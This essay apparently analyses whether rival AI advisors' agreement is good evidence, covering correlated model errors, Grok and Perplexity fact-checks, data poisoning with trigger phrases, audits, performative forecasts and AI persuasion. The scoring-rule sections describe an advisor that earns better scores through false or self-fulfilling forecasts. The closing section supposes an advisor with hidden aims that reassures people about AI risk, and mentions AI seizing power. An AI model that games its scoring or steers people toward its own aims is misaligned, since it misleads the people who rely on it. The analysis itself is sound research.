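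Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, as did models with the same basic design. But the mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The basic form of the measure is

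$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they score 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared each model with those from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. If this continues, better advisors will make fewer mistakes, but agreement between them will do less to rule out those that remain.

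In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that the majority of nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time.

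Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing one model from each company didn't help, because each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, though, so an "error" may only mean that the models read a sentence differently from most people.

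A test of legal knowledge gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote often went to a wrong one. A minister who consults several systems should therefore look at why one disagrees before accepting the majority answer.

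### Shared errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure barely changed when he removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. The table compares this with Kohli's panel and with five models that classified software packages in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026):

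| Task | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Software classification | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The forecasting figure overstates how much the models share their misjudgements. Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is always 0 or 1, so chance in the outcome moves every model's error in the same direction. If every event had a true chance of 60% and two forecasters made unrelated mistakes of about ten percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96, because the outcomes vary far more than the mistakes do.

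Another of Spiro's results is better evidence of a common fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Luck is unlikely to produce gaps that large over 568 questions. The effective-number formula would not detect such a bias, and anyone who relied on the three models agreeing would miss it too.

Spiro suggests three causes for the similarity: overlapping training text, similar training on human ratings, and similar network designs. He did not test them separately. He also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release correlated with the models' biases across five subject areas, at 0.87. This fits with models learning errors from human writing, but five areas are too few to establish it.

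In Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis, the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They suggest that switching to a different network design may not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

Extra training might do more to make models' forecasts differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compares forecasts on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The strongest unmodified models made closely matching predictions, while those of Grok 4 and a specially trained version of an open OpenAI model differed more from the rest. Such differences help only if they arise because the models make different mistakes, rather than because some make more.

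If rival systems were trained to predict events, as Shulman proposes, they would learn from the same outcomes as well as the same text, and shared outcomes are a good reason to agree. Geologists of different religions agree partly because they examine the same rocks. The teams could test whether this training makes their systems' errors less alike by measuring how correlated the errors are on checkable questions. A low correlation would make the systems' agreement on uncheckable questions stronger evidence, assuming the correlation was similar there.

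### Grok and Perplexity on political claims

People on X, Musk's social network, already consult rival AI systems about politics. They can reply to a post and ask Grok, or a competing system from Perplexity, whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

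Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false, and on the remaining third they disagreed more mildly. Professional fact-checkers also disagree, so flaws in the systems don't explain all of the disagreement. On a sample of 100 posts, fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%.

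Both systems were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. This partly supports Shulman's prediction, because Grok's users are mostly Republican, yet it did not simply take their party's side. The agreement between the systems doesn't establish that the ratings were right, since both may have relied on the same news reports and fact-checks.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found much more agreement in early 2026. They sampled 600 of Grok's verdicts, split equally among true, false and mixed, and ran the same posts through a Perplexity model. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones when it reached a conclusion. These percentages exclude posts on which either system was inconclusive, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier 52.6%. Perplexity reached a conclusion on 167 of the posts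 Grok rated mixed, and rated 100 of those accurate. Many public questions are more like the mixed posts than the clear-cut ones.

Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers. In 59.8% it referred to reports or searches without identifying them. So when Grok and Perplexity agree, a reader often can't tell whether they checked the claim separately or found the same article.

Rival systems differ more on some political positions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares six companies' models on 107 Swedish policy proposals. Claude's positions had an average correlation of 0.82 with those of the other models, and Grok's only 0.63. Positions on many such proposals depend on values, so accurate systems can still disagree about them.

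A system that differs from the others hasn't necessarily weighed the evidence independently either. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model except China's DeepSeek agreed that China does not respect minority rights. DeepSeek may differ because of pressure on its developer rather than a separate assessment of the evidence. In the same test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 took identical positions on every issue, so consulting both would have been no more informative than consulting one.

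### Planted and poisoned text

Rival systems may also agree because someone has misled them all. A propagandist can plant false claims on websites, and a model may find those claims during a web search or absorb them in training. An attacker can poison training data by adding documents designed to change a model's behaviour, perhaps only when a question contains a certain phrase. Removing a false web page can stop later searches from finding it, but anything a model learned from it in training stays in the model's weights until developers change them.

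Tommaso Canetta of Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking project, told the German broadcaster DW that Russian disinformation is polluting language models. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

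This figure doesn't measure poisoning, because a chatbot can repeat a falsehood that nobody planted. We can also infer little from the average about whether consulting several chatbots helps. A second chatbot would often expose the first one's error if each repeated three different false claims, but it would be useless if they all repeated the same three.

Even a small risk of shared contamination limits what agreement can prove. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, if a certain claim is false, planted text has led every system to endorse it. Unanimous endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of at most

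$$\frac{P(\text{all endorse} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{all endorse} \mid \text{false})} \le \frac{1}{0.05} = 20$$

whether there are five systems or 5,000. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand should end up no higher than 69%. The risk is probably greatest for contested claims shortly before an election, since those are the ones a propagandist has most reason to plant.

Builders could reduce the risk by choosing their sources separately. They could also include a model whose training text ends before the dispute began. It couldn't have learned the planted claims, but it would also lack any real evidence that appeared later.

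Giving models vetted evidence is another option. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests of 15 models from four companies on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. But if all the rivals use the same curated collection, a mistake in it will reach every system. Each party could have its own curators, but that would take more work and might make the collections more partisan.

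### What outsiders would need to see

The number of companies is a poor guide to the number of independent systems. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An outsider who didn't know how developers built these models would have treated their answers as independent evidence.

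| What outsiders see | What they could check | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The training data, or how the developer collected and filtered it | Whether rivals used the same sources or admitted planted text | Whether the developer left anything out |
| The written principles used in training | Whether the developer asked for a political slant | Whether the model follows the principles |
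| The weights and activations | Whether a probe or lie detector raises an alarm on uncheckable questions | Whether the model is sincerely mistaken |
| Proof that the public's model is the tested one | Whether the test results apply to it | Whether the tests were good enough |

In his project ideas for Forethought, Finnveden notes that this openness conflicts with trade secrets. Training data is valuable to competitors, and there is too much of it to search easily for bias. A company could instead describe how it gathered and filtered text from the internet. For later training, he thinks Anthropic's constitutional method helps, because a company can publish a short list of principles instead of all the examples based on them. Rival parties could read such a list quickly, but they would have to test the model to learn whether it follows the principles.

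Finnveden also considers reducing reliance on the developer by having the model give a long justification with each answer, ideally one that outsiders could check at every step. If the justification were solid enough, the model's reasons for writing it would matter less. He concedes that checking every step may be infeasible. For example, an estimate of what more vaccine funding would have achieved includes steps that depend on judgement.

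A company could show which model it has deployed by publishing a hash of the tested weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. An inspector with access to the company's servers could recalculate the hash, but ordinary users see only the answers. The hash also wouldn't cover standing instructions, search tools or filters, which can change the answers while the weights stay the same. In the Grok study, versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot on X did, which suggests that this gap matters.

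Auditors could also compare the two systems from outside by sending the same questions to the tested model and, through ordinary accounts, to the public service. As in the earlier test for serious errors, about 300 questions would probably reveal a difference that affected 1% of answers. The auditors would first have to measure how much the tested model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. They would need more questions, or a good guess about which topics to check, to find a change that affected only a few political topics.

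### Who does the checking

People may not believe a company's account of its own training. Finnveden's remedies include good policies for whistleblowers and third-party auditors. When the stakes are especially high, as in rivalry between states, he points to more advanced schemes that verify claims through the computing hardware. He also proposes working out what government auditors, opposition parties and international allies would each need in order to verify a developer's main claims, and urging them to get it.

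Including the opposition matters because a government's auditor may answer to one side. Shulman similarly says that referees from a single party are not a solid safeguard in a two-party election. He is discussing AI that might one day control police and armed forces, and he wants rival factions to audit such systems jointly. The same reasoning applies to an AI advisor that both parties are supposed to believe.

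Parties without many specialists may want AI to do the auditing, but correlated errors make AI audits less reliable too. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. In Goel and colleagues' tests, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A party that audited its rival's advisor with a similar model could therefore approve the errors it was looking for.

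Developers have begun to promise outsiders more access. In September 2026 the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could in principle examine all four things in the table, which nobody can do by questioning a public chatbot. How much they could establish would depend on what the company let them see and publish.

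Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that withheld its training data or weights from the auditor would break its promise but not the law. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. An overseer chosen by one party's president would have the weakness Shulman sees in single-party referees, even if that person worked carefully.

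In a bipartisan version, each party could appoint an evaluator with the same access to the weights, the training records and the running service. Each evaluator would choose test questions without showing them to the company or the other evaluator, and both would publish their results. Voters who can't follow the technical work would then have a report from someone on their own side. But if both evaluators used the same answer key or AI judge, both reports could contain its mistakes.

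## What changes once people rely on the advice

Even if evaluators from both parties approve an AI advisor, they will have tested it before many people relied on it. Once millions of people believe its forecasts, the forecasts can change the events they predict. Outsiders also have more reason to corrupt an advisor that people trust, and people who trust it may become less able to notice its mistakes.

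### Forecasts that alter what they predict

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money that the bank can't pay them all. A widely trusted AI advisor then publishes its own probability of a run, *f*. A high figure frightens customers into withdrawing, so assume that after publication the chance of a run is

$$0.1 + 0.8f$$

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run |
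|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

A public forecast is accurate only if it equals the probability of a run after people have heard it. If the forecast is *f*, that probability is 0.1 + 0.8*f*, which equals *f* only at 50%. The only accurate public forecast therefore makes a run five times as likely as silence would. An advisor that published the original 10% would raise the risk to 18%. If it then corrected its forecast to 18%, the risk would rise to 24.4%, and further corrections would bring both the forecast and the risk closer to 50%.

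Researchers call such forecasts performative. According to the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), they occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Forethought expects them to become a serious issue only once people place great trust in AI forecasters. These views are compatible, because the size of the effect depends on how many people follow the advisor. If few customers followed it and the 0.8 in the formula were 0.08, the accurate public forecast would be 10.9%, hardly different from 10%. Tests run while few customers follow the advisor could show that it predicts bank runs well, but not how its predictions would affect banks later, when many do.

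Sometimes several different forecasts would each be accurate if published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank for which this is true of forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. In other cases no forecast would be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) imagines a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 infections exceeds 50%. A high forecast is then wrong because distancing keeps infections low, and a low forecast is wrong because without distancing many people are infected. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that a model of a whole economy may also have no statistically correct public prediction.

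The Brier score no longer rewards accuracy in such cases. In the first bank example, the accurate forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are each ten points off, but both have a better expected score, 0.10, because they make the outcome easier to predict. An advisor trained only to get the best score would have no reason to prefer the forecast that makes the bank likely to survive over the one that makes it likely to collapse. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that normally gives honest forecasts the best expected score fails in some situations of this kind. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that such rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and considers auditing experts and penalising those who fail the audit.

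### What "accurate" should mean

A trusted advisor's forecast should do more than match the chance that results from publishing it, since forecasts of 10% and 90% that the same bank will fail can both do that. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes how an accurate forecast can also do harm. If a hospital stopped treating patients who a model predicted would die, more of them would die and the model would appear highly accurate.

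It is better to require a separate probability for each possible response. In the infection example, the advisor could forecast many infections without distancing and few with it, which stays correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that this approach is sure to work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response. The bank advisor could give one probability with a government guarantee of deposits and another without it, but customers who read the second figure might still panic. The advisor would therefore also have to tell the regulator that the risk is 10% if the forecast stays private and 50% if it becomes public. Secrecy is awkward when rival parties are supposed to check the advisor, but the regulator could give the forecast to both parties' evaluators and publish it later.

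Rewarding honest conditional forecasts is difficult too. Suppose policy A has a 60% chance of success and policy B has a 5% chance. If the advisor says so, the minister chooses A, and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the advisor claims that A is certain to fail, the minister chooses B, and the expected score improves to 0.0475. The false forecast about A is never scored because the minister never tries A. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses a known solution, in which the decision-maker chooses at random and gives every option some chance. Few ministers could promise to adopt a terrible policy occasionally. The paper itself proposes making forecasters compete so that one gains what another loses, which would at least suit a system with rival builders.

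### Persuasion and accuracy

An advisor's forecasts have these effects because people believe them, and an AI can be persuasive without being right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The model argued for a position the researchers had assigned. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

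The most effective of eight strategies was to offer facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using an AI whose ratings largely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

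| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the replies that another model predicted would persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

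The last row suggests that the falsehoods did not persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues think the falsehoods were more likely a by-product of whatever made the models persuasive. That is still a problem for a public advisor, because a developer who trained it to persuade people could unintentionally make it less accurate.

Several of the same researchers later compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a written conversation with a human or an AI. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

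| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind it.

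The AI probably led because it supplied more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write replies at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

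Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. An advisor that people consulted every week could renew its influence, but the experiments did not test this.

People also seemed largely unable to tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

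Public approval is therefore poor evidence of good judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of users approve of an advisor's answer when it is right and 65% approve when it is wrong. One user's approval (a likelihood ratio of about 1.08) would then raise our confidence in the answer from 50% to only 52%. Asking thousands of users would help little if they had all heard the same misleading argument. The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which an honest advisor would not have, but a poll of satisfied users couldn't show which kind of advisor they had used.

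### Epistemic misalignment and trust lock-in

In 2026 Forethought named epistemic misalignment as one of two dangers that arise when people can't easily check the tools they use to find out what is true. In epistemic misalignment, powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen when developers can't measure truth and instead reward a substitute, such as whether people find an explanation helpful. Using AI systems to judge the answers could help, but the judges' small errors might grow as each generation of systems trains the next.

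The other danger Forethought describes is trust lock-in, in which people commit to a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and the commitment sustains itself. People adopt tools they trust, and wide use makes a tool seem more trustworthy. The tool may then recommend itself and disparage its rivals. A mediocre product that arrived early could do this for ordinary commercial reasons, without any plot. If voters asked such an advisor whether a new competitor was more accurate, its answer could be biased in its own favour.

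The two dangers affect different services. Forethought worries most about epistemic misalignment in conceptual research, where nobody agrees on what counts as a good answer, and less about it in forecasting, where predictions can be checked against outcomes. It considers trust lock-in the main concern for tools that track misinformation. To guard against lock-in, it wants communities to be able to inspect rival systems and measure their behaviour. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money concentrate on publishing evaluations, which may cost less than building an advisor. People would have to get these evaluations from somewhere other than the advisor being evaluated.

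The reward for corrupting an advisor also grows as more people rely on it. Suppose a campaign values a changed vote at $5, and a hidden bias would change the votes of 2% of the advisor's users. With 100,000 users, the bias is worth $10,000 to the campaign. With 50 million, it is worth $5 million. An attacker could plant false text for the advisor to find, bribe an employee or put pressure on the company. If the advisor passed a security test when it had few users, that is weak evidence that it could withstand attackers with far more to gain.

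The advisor's owner faces the same temptation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind persuasive AI could sway public contests by choosing which positions their models argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. Auditors would therefore need to repeat their checks as an advisor's influence grows, and concentrate on the topics where someone would gain most from a bias.

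### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Relying on an advisor makes sense when it is more accurate than the alternatives. Over-reliance means accepting its answers when they are wrong, or on kinds of question where nobody has tested it. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, people usually ended up agreeing with a single advisor even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that researching a model's answers increased people's confidence even in the wrong ones. Neither result shows what happens after years of use.

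The evidence on lasting loss of skill is weaker. Marchal and colleagues warn of "cognitive deskilling", and fear that people may stop reviewing AI systems' work critically. They cite research from 2024 and 2025 on how language models affect users' cognitive abilities, but their own paper discusses what could happen rather than measuring it. In his project ideas for Forethought, Finnveden raises a concern about incentives. Until now, a group's influence has depended partly on having accurate beliefs. If AI made all the decisions, people's beliefs could become much less accurate without reducing their influence. He is unsure how much this incentive for accuracy has mattered in the past.

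If people lost skill by relying on an advisor, they would be less able to check it. Debate depends on judges who can follow an argument, expert standards depend on people with the expertise to set them, and a human baseline depends on people who can forecast without copying the AI. A government could watch for this decline by having its analysts record their own probabilities before they see the advisor's. If their Brier scores worsened over several years on questions of similar difficulty, they would be losing skill. The government could also keep a small team that works without the advisor, for comparison and in case the advisor fails.

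### Accepting an unwelcome answer

Shulman's proposal works only if some people accept answers that contradict their politics. The nearest evidence is encouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues looked at people who initially opposed the policy their conversation partner argued for. Of those who talked to an AI, 48% supported the policy afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. They also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the COVID-19 experiment, sceptics' accuracy rose by seven points after they watched AI systems debate.

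But these people heard arguments in a paid study, and in the first of the 2026 experiments the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A voter is more likely to read a one-line report of the AI systems' answer in a newspaper. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, so a single line would probably have even less effect. Trust in the source might make up for the missing argument. To test this, researchers could show partisans an advisor's record, give them a bare answer that contradicts their party, and ask for their views again months later. Another concern is that the AI in the experiments argued for whatever position its instructions named, so the people who changed their minds might not have resisted a false conclusion.

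Finnveden suggests asking different groups in advance what would convince them, for example a high test score or an endorsement from someone they trust. He warns that people find it hard to predict how they would react to a hypothetical system, especially when their reaction depends on how others react.

### Agreeing on the tests in advance

Finnveden argues for acting early, behind a veil of ignorance, because rivals who don't yet know whom a method will favour can judge it on its merits. Suppose two parties disagree about ten factual questions, exactly one party is right about each, and each expects to be right about seven. Both then expect to gain from an accurate advisor, so both have a reason to agree on how to test one. They could agree on the test questions, the scoring rule and the passing mark, and say publicly how much weight they would give to an advisor that passed. Finnveden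 thinks that having said this publicly might make people more inclined to accept the advisor's later answers.

Scientists already do something similar in adversarial collaborations, where researchers with conflicting theories design a study together to test their predictions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes the method's promise for breaking deadlocked debates.

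Overconfidence makes both parties willing to accept the bargain, but it also makes the bargain more likely to break down. Each expects to be right about seven of the ten questions. If one is, the other is right about only three and has lost four disputes it expected to win, which gives it a strong motive to find fault with the test. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says, "People don't change their minds." He also describes how he and Anne Treisman designed many experiments together, most of them successful, but still disagreed about the nature of the effect they were studying.

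Some of the losers' objections may also be correct. The company may have replaced the tested model with a new version, or the advisor's forecasts may have started to alter events. A pact that ruled out all later objections would protect a bad test along with a good one. The parties could instead list in advance the findings that would cancel a result, such as proof that the advisor had seen the answers, and name the people who would rule on them. A losing party could still reject the outcome, but voters would see that its complaint wasn't on the list. That might be enough, since Shulman's plan can work if some of the party's voters notice this, even if its leaders don't concede.

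Americans in the 2025 survey saw nearly all the models they compared as left-leaning, so a conservative might already suspect which side an advisor would take before any test began. It may be easiest to agree on a test for questions that are not yet partisan.

### Advice about AI itself

Finnveden hopes that trusted advice would help societies deal with AI. In his project ideas for Forethought, he argues that very few people want an AI with aims of its own to seize power violently. He thinks most of the risk of an existential catastrophe from such AI comes from people underestimating the danger. If so, excellent and trusted analysis would prevent much of the harm. AI could also help design treaties and ways to monitor them. Other proponents expect good advisors to recognise the danger of letting AI improve itself without control, and to warn against it in time for countries to coordinate.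 The advice would also cover when to act. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that a pause in AI development would have far more effect later, and that pausing too early could use up the willingness to do it again.

The hope depends first on good advice arriving in time. Finnveden says it is unclear whether AI will be able to analyse these problems before it can cause them. The best human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly been wrong about AI progress, and there are no past AI takeovers on which an advisor could build a track record.

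The advisor may not be impartial about whether to slow AI development. Its developer could lose a great deal of money if the advisor recommended slowing down, and might train it not to raise concerns about the risks. An advisor with hidden aims would have its own reason to reassure people. Rival companies' systems might agree that the risk is low because all the companies want to continue, so their agreement would be less convincing than agreement about vaccines.

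Mistakes may also explain less of the danger than Finnveden thinks. A government could believe a warning and still carry on because it expected its rivals to. This would fit Gooen's view that bad decisions come more often from conflicts of interest than from a lack of intelligence. Advice could still help if it showed the governments how to verify an agreement.

Finally, a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose an advisor gives a 30% chance of a disaster, governments take precautions, and nothing happens. Critics will say the precautions were unnecessary. The advisor could guard against this by publishing two forecasts, such as 30% without the precautions and 2% with them. Events could then give some evidence about the second forecast, but nobody would observe what would have happened without the precautions.
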